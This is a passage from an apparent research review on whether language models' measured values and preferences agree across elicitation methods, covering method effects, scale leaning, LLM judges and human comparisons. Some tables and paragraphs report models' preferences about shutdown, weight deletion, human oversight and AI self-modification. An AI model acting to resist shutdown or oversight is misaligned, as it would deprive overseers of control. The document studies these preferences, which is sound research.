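Hung also analysed each outcome separately. The question is then whether the five models keep their order on that outcome when the method changes, which makes it a test of agreement across models. The coefficients range from 0 to .894:

| Outcome | Model | Model × method | Noise | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human oversight | .154 | .047 | .223 | .894 |
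| Criticism | .048 | .023 | .240 | .769 |
| Properties of a successor model | .155 | .195 | .346 | .746 |
| Shutdown | .013 | .090 | .295 | .305 |
| Running as parallel instances | .005 | .029 | .238 | .255 |
| Weight deletion | .000 | .683 | .490 | .000 |

Human oversight is the only outcome with a coefficient above .80, and that coefficient applies to the average of all five methods. If a researcher used only two methods and asked five times with each, the expected correlation between them across models would be .154 / (.154 + .047 + .223/5), or about .63. That is still much better agreement than most studies of values have found.

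Five models is a small sample for this kind of analysis. A rough interval for oversight runs from .60 to .99, so the models probably differ dependably to some degree. The intervals for criticism and successor properties start at .14 and .05, so those two topics could easily be near the top by chance.

A low coefficient can also have different causes. For parallel instances, all the variances are small, which suggests that the models barely differ on that outcome by any method. For weight deletion, the models differ a great deal, but their order changes from method to method. The stable part was also zero for compute reduction, memory between conversations and leaving a distressing interaction. These results show only that the differences between models were not consistent across the five methods, not that models are indifferent to these outcomes.

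### What the main figure leaves out

The ratio of .876 depends on both how much the models differ and how good the methods are. If the models' stable differences were twice as large, the model × outcome variance would be four times as large, or .1116. With the same methods, the ratio would fall to .1963 / (.1963 + .1116), about .64.

The five models in the analysis had quite similar average profiles, with correlations between .62 and .95. Claude and Hermes, which Hung had to leave out, correlated less with these five, at .13 to .54 for Claude and .13 to .26 for Hermes. Including them might have shown larger stable differences, but it might also have added noise, since only 63.3 per cent of Claude's answers and 37.1 per cent of Hermes's were usable. Hermes and Llama started from the same base weights and differ only in their later training, but their correlation of .05 is hard to interpret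 because so few of Hermes's answers were usable.

Standardised scores leave out how readily a model accepts outcomes in general, so the study can only show whether methods agree on the order of the outcomes.

Each method also used a single prompt format. If a different wording of the same ramp would have changed the order of the outcomes, that effect counts as a method effect, even though averaging over several wordings could remove it. Hung had planned to vary the wording and the deployment context but kept both fixed.

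The results are hardest to extend to values in general, because whether a model accepts being shut down is a preference about one outcome, and several values could influence it. The methods were also mostly trade-offs and choices. Hung ran an open-ended interview but did not score it, could not get permission in time for a questionnaire on well-being, and never built a planned behavioural task. So .876 is an estimate of how much trade-off methods disagree, and a design that included surveys and open-ended text could give a higher or lower figure.

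### Comparison with human measures

Human measures also contain a large share of method variance. Cote and Buckley (1987), in *Estimating Trait, Method, and Error Variance*, reanalysed 70 published data sets and found that traits accounted for less than half of the variance on average. Doty and Glick analysed every matrix published in six social science journals over 12 years and attributed 46 per cent of the variance to constructs and 32 per cent to methods. *Method Effects, Measurement Error, and Substantive Conclusions* (2010) reported a lower method share of 18 per cent for organisational research.

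From Doty and Glick's figures, the method's share of the systematic variance in human data is 32 / (32 + 46), or .41. Hung's .876 does not show that model preferences depend on the method twice as much as human traits do, because the two ratios use different parts of the variance. In reviews of human data, method variance is mainly a person's tendency to score high or low on everything measured by one method, such as a lenient rater's effect on all of someone's ratings. In a panel of models this is the model × method part, which Hung's standardisation set to zero. His ratio uses the three-way interaction, which most human studies cannot separate from noise.

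A fair comparison would give people the same forced choices, ramps and exchange rates, with outcomes that matter to them, and analyse the human and model scores in the same way. Until someone does this, the human figures show only that a measure can be useful even if the trait accounts for less than half of its variance.

### Reconciling the trade-off studies

Hung summarises the five earlier studies whose results he wanted to reconcile:

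| Study | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mazeika and colleagues (2025) | Many choices between pairs of outcomes | Coherent preferences, more so in larger models |
| Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) | Points against a rising cost | Coherent preferences in 10.4% of combinations of model and category, none in 54.2% |
| Keeling and colleagues (2024) | Points against a cost described in numbers or in words | Different answers to the two descriptions |
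| Tagliabue and Dung (2025) | What a model reports and what it chooses in a task | The two can disagree |
| Trhlik and colleagues (2026) | Exchange rates derived from utilities | Rates change with the deployment context |

Hung took his forced-choice prompt from the first study and his numerical ramp from the second. With the same models and outcomes, the two methods ranked the outcomes in unrelated orders, so a difference in method could explain much of the conflict between the studies. It is only part of an explanation, because coherence concerns the answers to one method, such as whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Two methods could each produce perfectly coherent preferences and still order the outcomes differently. Hung collected data to test whether Mikaelson and colleagues' rate of coherence would hold for his models, but did not complete the analysis.

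His result for the two ramps is easier to reconcile with Keeling and colleagues' findings. Models may give up points at different levels when a penalty is described in words instead of numbers, but still rank the outcomes in roughly the same order. The correlation of .86 is compatible with this, because standardising removes any overall difference in level.

Even within one method, a model's ranking of options can be more stable than the strength of its preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and responded smoothly to small changes in return and risk. But adding a third option clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two, and moving an option to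 a different position could change how much the model valued it. Such shifts rarely reverse a choice unless the model is nearly indifferent, but they change the gaps between fitted utilities. Exchange rates derived from those gaps should therefore be less reliable than the ranking.

A harder test is whether a fitted preference affects what a model does in an unrelated task. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities to models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. It then gives each model tasks, such as writing an essay or translating from Chinese, where success leads to an outcome from the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. If utilities worked as incentives, models should do better when success leads to an outcome they prefer. The study reports a gap between utility and behaviour. This could mean the utilities describe little beyond the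 choices themselves, but a model that always does its best would show the same gap even if its preferences were real.

### One utility function for fifteen tasks

If different tasks reflect the same preferences, one utility function should describe choices in all of them. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, fitted such a function to 15 choice tasks, most of them from behavioural economics. In simplified form, the utility of an outcome is

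U = θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a Y] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E,

where X is the model's own payoff, Y another person's payoff and E the benefit to the environment. The weights θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env show how much the model cares about money, equality and the environment, and θ_a is the share of its concern for money that goes to the other person.

Suppose a model can take 10 tokens and leave the other person none, or take 6 and give the other person 8. If it cares only about money and θ_a is .5, the first option is worth 5 and the second 7, so it should share. If θ_a is 0, the options are worth 10 and 6, so it should take the 10.

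Abels and colleagues tested three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. In the choice tasks, all three gave the other person's payoff about as much weight as their own and gave the environment a high weight. The models then played three games with a scripted partner. One game was about contributing to a public good, one about preventing a collective loss and one about sharing a limited resource. In all three games, the weight on the other person's payoff (θ_a) was close to zero, and the environmental weight was much lower than in the choice tasks.

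Poor planning might make a model look selfish in a game of several rounds. To rule this out, the researchers used the preferences from the choice tasks to predict moves in the final round, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In every game, the models still earned more for themselves than the predicted moves would have earned.

The fit is weak evidence that the 15 tasks agree. A fitting procedure finds the best compromise, so it returns one set of weights even if different tasks favour quite different ones. The failure to predict the games is more informative, although the games differed from the tasks in several ways at once. For example, the games included a partner who also made moves, and a model may treat a game as a contest it is supposed to win.

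Preference estimates from different games agreed better with each other than with estimates from the choice tasks, most clearly for money and the environment. This resembles Hung's finding that methods agree within a family, but it comes from models playing 23 assigned characters, such as someone who cares only about the environment. With characters this different, even the choice tasks recovered the intended priorities fairly well. Across all four preference dimensions, the intended and estimated weights correlated .83 in the tasks and .87 to .92 in the games.

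The exact weights still depended on the method. For the character who cares only about the environment, the environmental weight should be 1. It averaged .945 in the choice tasks and .985 in the game about a collective loss, but .423 in the game about a shared resource. Taking less of that resource can both protect it and raise a player's earnings, so the same move can reflect concern for the environment or for money. This may partly explain the low weight.

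## What method effects are made of

The variance shares measure how much of a score changes with the method, but not why. A method effect can come from how a model uses a scale, what it infers about a question's purpose, how readily it describes itself in human terms, or who scores its answers. Each cause distorts different entries of the matrix and needs a different control.

### Leaning towards one end of a scale

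Some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Psychologists call this acquiescence, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10 per cent for its effect in human surveys. Language models have comparable biases, but not always towards agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no", and that such preferences persist in current instruction-tuned and reasoning models.

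Reversed items make it possible to separate such a lean from the trait. "I worry about things" is a forward item for neuroticism, because agreement indicates more of the trait, while "I keep my cool" is a reversed one. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe the answer of model i to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij.

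Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the model's lean, ε is noise, and k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model with a trait level of 4 and no lean averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reversed ones. A model with a trait level of 3 and a lean of +1 averages 4 on both.

Over many items, a model's forward average is therefore θ + b and its reversed average is 2m − θ + b. If trait and lean are unrelated, the covariance of these two averages across models is

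var(b) − var(θ).

The two averages correlate negatively when respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively when they differ mainly in how they lean.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 in people and +.68 in models. For the other four traits, it ranged from −.69 to −.75 in people and from +.61 to +.81 in models. Without the five models that gave the same number for every item, the models' correlations were still between +.55 and +.74.

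The lean's share of the stable differences between respondents is (1 + r) / 2, where r is this correlation. For neuroticism, the share is 9 per cent in people and 84 per cent in models. Across all five traits, it ranges from 9 to 16 per cent in people and from 81 to 90 per cent in models.

Shares as large as the models' would badly distort the matrix for any survey that has only forward items. Suppose that a model leans equally on every item, that the survey is long enough to make noise negligible, and that a second method measures the trait equally well but has an unrelated lean of the same size. The neuroticism shares then imply these correlations:

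| | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two unrelated traits, same method | .84 | .09 |
| One trait, two methods | .16 | .91 |

Different values could look almost identical within such a survey, and two methods that both detect a value could seem to disagree about it. Assuming that the leans are unrelated is extreme, but Meyer and colleagues found that a model's lean was less stable between questionnaires and tasks than among questionnaires or among tasks.

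The lean can account for a large share of the differences between respondents without being large itself, because its share also depends on how much they differ in the trait. Among people, it accounts for 16 per cent of the stable differences in agreeableness scores. If people leaned as they do now but differed a third as much in agreeableness, that share would rise to more than 60 per cent. The lean's share among models, 81 to 90 per cent, may therefore be high partly because the models are similar, and correcting for bias would not change that similarity.

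Larger models lean only slightly less. Across 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between size and how strongly they leaned was between −.14 and −.25, depending on the trait, and was never significant. With so few models, even the −.25 has an interval of about −.50 to .04, so a moderate decline remains possible. Ten proprietary models leaned about half as much as the open ones on average. They matched the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but leaned about twice as much as that person on openness and extraversion. These models were available in spring 2026, and newer ones may lean less.

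### What reversed items repair

Researchers recode reversed items before averaging, so that high numbers always indicate more of the trait. A lean then raises the forward items and lowers the recoded ones. If a proportion p of the items is reversed, the model's average score is

θ + (1 − 2p)b,

and the lean cancels out when exactly half the items are reversed. The neuroticism scale has 27 reversed items out of 60, which leaves a tenth of the lean in the score. By the shares given earlier, the lean then contributes only about 5 per cent of the stable variance. The figure of 84 per cent thus describes the raw answers to this questionnaire and not the neuroticism scores that researchers usually calculate from it. For a questionnaire with no reversed items, it would describe both.

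Balanced items remove the lean but can't create differences in the trait. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks, five on personality and 24 on willingness to take risks. Where few or no items were reversed, the models' answers to different items correlated .61 on average, and Cronbach's alpha ranged from .85 to .96, which most researchers would accept as good reliability. On balanced scales and tasks, the average correlation fell to near zero in models but stayed well above zero in people.

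Alpha even fell to −.52 on one task. This can happen because the average covariance between n balanced items, after recoding, is

var(θ) − var(b) / (n − 1),

which is negative if the lean is strong and the test short. Alpha therefore understates how well a short balanced test measures the trait. On a 60-item scale with a bias share of 84 per cent, the correction amounts to only about 9 per cent of the trait variance, so it cannot explain poor consistency on a long scale.

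Choice tasks also need balancing. If option B is always the riskier lottery, a model that favors the label B will appear risk-seeking. Didenko and colleagues describe this preference as a fixed offset for each model, and asking more questions in the same layout only measures that offset more precisely.

All of this evidence concerns personality and risk, so researchers still need to run the same test on values. They can't do this with the current PVQ because none of its portraits are reversed. They would have to write portraits of people who care little about a value, such as someone who never locks the door and sees no need to. If differences in models' security ratings reflect real differences in values, models that rate the original security portraits highly should rate the reversed ones low. Centring removes a model's lean only if the lean is equal across all portraits.

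Reversing the response scale on half of the items would take less effort, though Meyer and colleagues describe this idea as untested. It should cancel a preference for high numbers or for one position on the scale, but not a tendency to answer "like me" wherever that label appears.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models yes-or-no questions about whether an action was wise, then reversed the question in three different wordings, such as whether the action was a mistake. Seven models kept their stance under all three. Among them, several models from the Gemma, Phi and Mistral families said "yes" to "wise" 19 to 36 per cent of the time and "yes" to the reversed questions 75 to 90 per cent of the time, so they were cautious either way. Four other models switched their stance under all three wordings, as a model would if it tended to answer "no" regardless of the question.

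Rewording the question without reversing it exposed almost none of this, since 15 or all 16 models still looked cautious under each of five paraphrases. Paraphrasing a survey is therefore no substitute for reversing some of its items. Calibration is another possible remedy. Researchers estimate a model's preference for an answer from an input with no content, then correct its other answers for that preference.

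### Questions that reveal what they measure

A model may also answer consistently because it recognises what the items have in common. Song and colleagues showed seven models a questionnaire item with the definition of a value or trait and asked whether the item measured that value or trait. The models' F1 scores ranged from .69 to .83 on four established questionnaires, but were only .09 on the prewritten answers to everyday queries from Value Portrait.

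That contrast somewhat overstates how hard it is to identify values from the everyday answers. Some of those answers' labels are probably accidental, so even a perfect reader could not recover them all from the text.

A stronger test is to disguise the questionnaire. Song and colleagues rewrote every item of the 40-item PVQ and a 44-item personality inventory, replacing obvious words with less direct descriptions. For example, they replaced "talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when everyone else has nothing left to say. Eight models then answered both versions.

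| | 40-item PVQ | Personality inventory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well models recognised the target (F1) | .70 to .63 | .85 to .68 |
| Variation in item scores explained by the target | 53% to 43% | 49% to 24% |
| Variation expected by chance | 23% | 9% |
| Models that became less consistent | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| p-value for the change in consistency | .078 | .004 |

The result is clear for personality but only suggestive for values, possibly because models recognised the rewritten value portraits almost as well as the originals. Explained variation fell at similar rates for each point of recognition F1 lost, by about 1.3 points for values and 1.5 for personality, so a better disguise might make the effect on values just as clear.

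Disguising the items raised the average agreement between the questionnaires and the answer probabilities. Worse items should agree less with other measures, so this is evidence against the explanation that the rewritten items are simply worse measures, which people would also answer less consistently. Giving both versions to people would test that explanation more directly.

Training models to follow instructions seems to make obvious items more influential. In four pairs of models before and after such training, the share of variation explained by the target value rose from 42 to 61 per cent on the original portraits but stayed at about 45 per cent on the disguised ones. The contrast held in all four pairs. Song and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of .0625, the lowest possible with four pairs.

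Recognisable items raise the reliability of a survey and make the values it measures look more distinct. They do not improve the survey's agreement with dilemmas or free text, which lack the same cues.

### Giving the answer that sounds best

A model that recognises an item can also choose the most flattering answer, and reversed items do not prevent this. To look agreeable, a model would accept the forward items and reject the reversed ones, as an agreeable respondent would. In the response model, this behaviour counts as part of the trait rather than the lean.

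*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji) measured socially desirable responding by changing the instructions. Each model played 50 invented people with known personality profiles, answering as each person once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The measure was the average shift between the two sets of scores, divided by the standard deviation of the shifts.

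This measure would show little desirable responding in a model that already gives the most flattering answers when told to be honest, because its answers cannot become much more flattering. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts also makes a small shift look large if it is nearly the same for every persona.

As a control, Okada and colleagues paired equally desirable-sounding statements about different traits and asked how much more accurate one was than the other. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated each statement's desirability from 1 to 9, and the ratings within a pair never differed by more than 0.18. The shift shrank, but the scores still largely recovered the personas' intended profiles, which random answers would not have done.

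Comparing statements can also distort scores. If a researcher gives one point to the chosen statement in each of 30 pairs, every respondent's points add up to 30, so a high score for one trait forces lower scores elsewhere. The resulting negative correlations make traits look more distinct than they are, as centring does. Okada and colleagues avoided this by estimating the traits with a Thurstonian model instead of counting points. The ranking task of Zheng and colleagues also has fixed totals, because its columns have fixed sizes. Every model therefore has the same mean and spread, which rules out differences in scale use but makes the scores for different values depend on each other.

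### One broad factor behind 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found that much of the variation between 50 models on 45 questionnaires, including a Schwartz values survey, follows a single pattern. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and found the weighted combination of scores, or component, that captured the most variation between models. This component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance, and the next accounted for 12.0 per cent. If the scores were unrelated, the largest component in a panel of this size would account for only about 8 per cent.

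There is no human figure to compare with the 47.1 per cent. People's scores on many of these questionnaires would correlate too, because several cover anxiety, distress or the control of emotions.

A simple lean towards high numbers does not fit the individual items. Models at one end of the component gave higher ratings to a statement about overwhelming emotions and lower ratings to one about usually staying calm. Such a lean could otherwise produce a component like this, especially because Plisiecki and colleagues did not use the conventional scores but weighted the items by a factor estimated from the models' own answers. That factor would pick up a lean if the lean was what mainly separated the models.

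Some items may seem to contradict this only because their answer scale is reversed. Seven of the ten strongest negative correlations come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, and include statements about worrying and being hurt by criticism. The questionnaire's published version runs from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". If the researchers kept that order, a negative correlation on these items means more agreement, and the component follows the meaning of the answers rather than the size of the numbers.

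Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the component partly reflects how readily a model claims human experience. To test this, they also asked the models to answer as a typical human would. The variance between models on a typical item fell by about 61 per cent. Some drop is unsurprising, because the instruction gave all the models the same person to imitate. The largest drops are more informative, because they included items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy.

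Two of the largest drops in variance came from the values survey. When the models imitated a human instead of answering without a role, the variance of their ratings fell by a factor of about 16 for seeking pleasure in life and 13 for valuing one's creativity and individuality. A hedonism score may therefore partly measure whether a model will describe itself as enjoying life.

Three psychology students then rated 300 items without seeing the models' answers. Among the 289 items that could be matched to the component, those about inner life were more positively related to it (a standardised coefficient of .23), and socially desirable ones more negatively (−.41). Six rated properties together explained 22.1 per cent of the differences between items. Both self-presentation and desirability seem to contribute, but most of the pattern remains unexplained. If the questionnaires' scales ran in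 different directions, that would have made this analysis less precise and could have lowered the percentage explained.

The component could still reflect a real difference between models. A model that readily describes itself as lonely in a questionnaire may do the same in conversation, and developers might want to know that. But the difference would be in how models talk about themselves, not in dozens of separate traits. It also doesn't depend simply on which company made the model, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro were almost two thirds of the full range apart.

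In a multitrait-multimethod study, a factor this broad is most likely to mislead when both methods are questionnaires, because a researcher who skips the discriminant criteria can mistake it for convergent validity.

### When the scorer shares the bias

A model's free text avoids rating scales, but using a language model to judge that text can bring back some of the same tendencies. In Contreras's study, language model judges' ratings of responsiveness matched the tested models' self-reports more closely than people's ratings did (.53 against .18). The judges may share the tested models' idea of what a good assistant sounds like, which would make their agreement with the self-reports partly circular.

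The evidence for this is weak. The difference between .53 and .18 has a p-value of .042, but Contreras examined five tendencies, and a simple correction for five tests would raise it to about .21. Noise in people's ratings also explains part of the gap. Their ratings of responsiveness had a reliability of .47, so even if people and judges perceived exactly the same quality, a correlation of .53 with the judges' ratings would fall to about .36 (.53 × √.47) with people's. The confidence interval for the observed .18, which runs from −.21 to .46, includes that value.

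Contreras also applied a test that noise in the human ratings cannot distort. If self-reports, human ratings and judges' ratings reflect only one quality in common, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least as large as the product of their correlations with the judges' ratings. That product is about .3. The observed correlation of .18 is .14 lower, but the interval for the difference runs from −.36 to .07, which includes zero, so a single common quality remains possible. An earlier version of the analysis rejected that possibility, but correcting a scoring error weakened the result.

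One finding does favour a shared standard. The correlation between self-reports and judges rose from .53 to .67 after Contreras controlled for the answers' length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these surface features don't explain the correlation. Judges do rely heavily on length elsewhere. Their verbosity ratings correlated .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings. A researcher who scores values with a judge should therefore have people rate a sample of the same texts.

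Judges can also differ in ways that correlations with human ratings don't show. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 Portuguese-language school essays on five skills. The judges' marks all correlated similarly with human marks (.47 to .56), but the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale.

A constant difference in strictness between judges can look like a difference between models only when different judges score different models. This could have happened in Contreras's study, where no judge rated models from its own company, so ten of the 25 models had two judges instead of three.

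Changing the judge partway through a study creates the same problem. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the marks, by up to 133 points. Asking the same judge repeatedly made its marks more stable but no more accurate.

A judge that scores several qualities in one response may also show a halo effect. In the essay study, scoring each skill in a separate call halved the effect. It is unclear whether the judges showed a stronger halo effect than trained people. A planned comparison suggested that they might, but a closer comparison using the same marking scheme found no convincing difference. If the effect applies to value scores as it does to essay marks, a judge that rates an answer highly overall could raise its scores for benevolence and universalism together.

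### Matching controls to effects

Some controls create problems of their own, as fixed totals do in forced choices, so a study may need several of them together.

| Effect | How it distorts the matrix | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean towards one end of the scale | Raises reliability and correlations between different values in a survey; lowers agreement with methods that have another lean | Equal numbers of forward and reversed items |
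| Preference for an option's label or position | Shifts every value tied to that option, by an amount that differs between models | Every question in both orders |
| Frequent neutral answers | Leaves some values with few comparisons, which weakens agreement between methods | Neutral answers reported separately for each value |
| Recognisable items | Raises a survey's reliability but not its agreement with other methods | Disguised items, also tested on people |
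| Socially desirable answers | Raises correlations between desirable values, and agreement between methods that invite such answers | Choices between equally desirable statements |
| Fixed totals in choices or rankings | Lowers correlations between different values | A statistical model of the choices instead of a count |
| Claims to human experience | Raises correlations between questionnaires, whatever they measure | Items that don't presuppose human experience; a second method that is not a questionnaire |
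| Halo effect in a judge | Raises correlations between different values in text | A separate call for each value |
| Standard shared by judge and self-report | Raises same-value correlations between surveys and text | Human ratings of a sample of the texts |
| Different judges or versions for different models | Adds differences between models that have nothing to do with their values | The same judge and version throughout, checked on a fixed set of texts |

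## What weak agreement says about a model's values

Weak agreement between methods does not by itself show that a model has no values. It has at least five possible explanations, and several may hold at once. Each predicts something about the rest of the data, so researchers can test it against results they already have.

| Explanation | What else researchers should find |
| --- | --- |
| No stable values | Poor agreement within each method too, especially when the questions are reworded |
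| Faulty methods | The better methods agree with each other and forecast behaviour outside the test |
| Separate dispositions | Methods of the same kind agree, methods of different kinds do not, and each kind forecasts only behaviour like itself |
| Dependence on context | Scores by one method change with the context, and different methods agree when the context is the same |
| Models too alike | Even good methods correlate weakly across models, but the correlations rise in a more varied panel |

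### No stable values

Developers train language models on text by people who disagree about what matters, and this training doesn't guarantee that a model has a single set of priorities. A model might just continue each prompt in a plausible way, so that any values in its answer come from the prompt. Ye and colleagues note in their review that models' questionnaire answers often differ from their open-ended answers, which challenges the assumption that values are stable across situations.

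Hung's variance estimates show that this is not the whole explanation, because repeated answers by one method differ much less than answers by different methods. With every question asked once, the estimates imply that two profiles of the same model should correlate about .69 if one method produced both, but only about .21 if two methods did. He used a temperature of 1, so the .69 is not just the automatic repeatability of a model at temperature 0. But he kept the prompts the same between repetitions, so the .69 could include a habit such as preferring one option.

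Models are often less consistent when questions are reworded. In experiments that Lin describes, changing the labels on two options reversed many moral preferences. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed the answers "equal" and "it depends", many models chose them in most comparisons. A model may thus have no settled order for privacy and care but still reliably put both above creativity. A lack of stable values is therefore a good explanation for weak agreement on close comparisons, such as privacy against care, but a poor one for weak agreement on broad priorities.

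Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's unstable answers vary around a stable centre. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji in each tweet five times, at a temperature of 0.2. More than half of the tweets received inconsistent answers, but the models repeated their most common answer far more often than that answer was correct. This is weak evidence about values, because a tweet may not reveal which emoji its author chose. In the survey part of the study, 11 of 21 models gave answers that varied less than those of people in the least varied country. But a model that answered at random could also show little variation, because averaging over many questions cancels out randomness.

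### Faulty methods

A model could have clear priorities that one or both methods fail to detect, and there is good evidence that the methods have faults. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale accounts for most of the differences between models' raw answers. Scorers also disagree about which values the same text expresses. Agreement rose after some changes to the methods, such as letting a model decline to choose between abstract values or disguising what a questionnaire measures.

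But random error cannot explain all of the disagreement. Hung's simulations showed that differences in precision between his methods were too small to produce his result. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, self-reports and people's ratings of caution were both fairly reliable, yet they did not correlate positively. If the self-reports are wrong there, they must be wrong in a consistent way.

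Deciding which method is better requires an outside standard, and researchers do not agree on one. Han and colleagues treat survey scores as the ground truth for people, because people do not always act on their values. For models, they consider it reasonable to infer values from free-text answers, assuming that these reflect the model's internal preferences. By this standard, when a survey and free-text answers disagree, the survey is right about a person but wrong about a model. This choice may be sensible, but it assumes in advance which method is faulty.

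It would be fairer to judge a measure by how well it predicts behaviour outside the test. Results so far are mixed. Fish and colleagues found that questionnaires predicted how risky a model's advice was, but *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between models' fitted utilities and their performance on tasks.

### Separate dispositions

The methods may agree weakly because each measures something different, not because any of them is faulty. Chiu and colleagues distinguish stated, revealed and expressed preferences, where expressed preferences are the values that appear in a model's conversations with users. Training might shape these separately. For example, a developer could train a model to describe itself modestly without affecting how it chooses between actions. If the three are unrelated, researchers should not pool them, because the average would describe none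 of them.

This would explain why Hung, as well as Song and colleagues, found that methods of the same kind agreed much more closely than methods of different kinds. But a bias shared by methods of the same kind would produce the same pattern. To rule out such a bias, researchers would need to show, for instance, that survey scores predict how a model describes itself to users, while dilemma scores predict what it does as an agent.

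Some studies also find links between supposedly separate methods, as Fish and colleagues did between questionnaires and written advice. In STONIC, ratings and choices matched fairly well when both concerned the same responses to the same situation. Agreement therefore seems to depend on what a question is about as well as on whether the model rates, chooses or writes.

### Values that depend on context

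A model's priorities could be stable within one kind of task but differ between tasks or between the characters (personas) it plays. Long and colleagues, cited by Hung, distinguish the model, the instance (one running copy) and the persona. A test may not show which of these it measured.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) kept the method the same and changed only the context. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. A line before the question named the task, and a line after the options instructed the model to reason within it. The model could then write up to 768 tokens before choosing. In a fifth, neutral condition, the prompt contained only the question.

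In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on four subjective questions, such as which has "better vibes", and two factual ones, such as which has the higher life expectancy. The researchers repeated every comparison 20 times in each context, with the countries in both orders. They found a significant difference between contexts in 37 per cent of the 300 combinations of model, question and pair of contexts.

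They also tested whether superficial changes to the prompt had the same effect, using Llama 3.3 70B:

| What changed | Significant differences |
| --- | --- |
| Context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

About 5 per cent of such tests are significant by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect. Context shifted every model's rankings in the same direction. Compared with its own average over the five contexts, each model ranked Global South countries higher in vlog scripts and Global North countries higher in the neutral condition. Most surveys and dilemmas use prompts with no stated context, and the results from such prompts are therefore not an average of the results from other contexts.

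The second experiment fitted utilities to choices among 50 outcomes in six domains, including money, human life and the model's own survival. The order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of .96. This is partly because the outcomes ranged from nuclear war to receiving a dollar, which a model with almost any priorities would rank the same way. Among the outcomes about human life, the average fell to .88, and for the most different pair of contexts it was .71, averaged over the five models.

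The exchange rates were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Part of this is noise, because the highest and lowest of five estimates will differ even if context has no effect. The ratios are also very sensitive when one of the utilities is close to zero, because small changes in it can change the ratio a lot. Even so, some of the changes would matter in practice. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other contexts.

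Context can thus explain why close rankings and exchange rates vary between studies, but it explains much less of the conflict between methods. Trhlik and colleagues' outcomes about the model itself, such as stopping its shutdown, resemble Hung's. The order of these outcomes correlated .94 between contexts on average, though there were only a few of them. Hung kept the context fixed, and his forced choices and numerical ramp still correlated only .01.

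It is also unclear whether the priorities that changed were the model's own. A model writing a Reddit post may produce what a Reddit user would be likely to say. Trhlik and colleagues did not assign personas, but a model asked for a vlog script has to write in the user's voice. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects. The difference may not matter to someone reading the post, but it matters for predicting what the model will do when it acts for itself.

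Properly testing whether context is the main cause of weak agreement requires several methods in each of several contexts. If it is, a model's ratings, choices and free text should agree within each context, even where they differ between contexts. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, a tutorial for psychologists, explains how to separate stable traits from the effects of situations and methods in such data.

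### Models that are too alike

Correlations across models can be low simply because the models hardly differ. Ye and colleagues report that alignment training makes the values models express more uniform. In an additional experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, nine models each wrote 2,500 texts, which the researchers scored for emotions and personality traits. The order of the models changed with the context. Average agreement (Kendall's W) was .66, equivalent to a rank correlation of about .58 between two contexts. But the median difference in scores was only 0.3 percentage points, so even a small effect of context could reorder the models.

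Similarity between models cannot explain why two methods rank the same model's values differently, as when privacy ranks 14th by one method and first by the other. It also does not explain cases where other measures find differences between the models, as people's ratings of caution did.

### People fail a similar test

Psychologists and economists have the same problem measuring people's willingness to take risks. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports a study that gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of this willingness. Some were questionnaires, and some asked how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling. Others were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, and most of these were for real money.

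| Measures compared | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Two questionnaire measures | .20 |
| Two tasks | .08 |
| Questionnaire and task | .06 |
| Questionnaire and reported risky activities | .13 |
| Task and reported risky activities | .03 |

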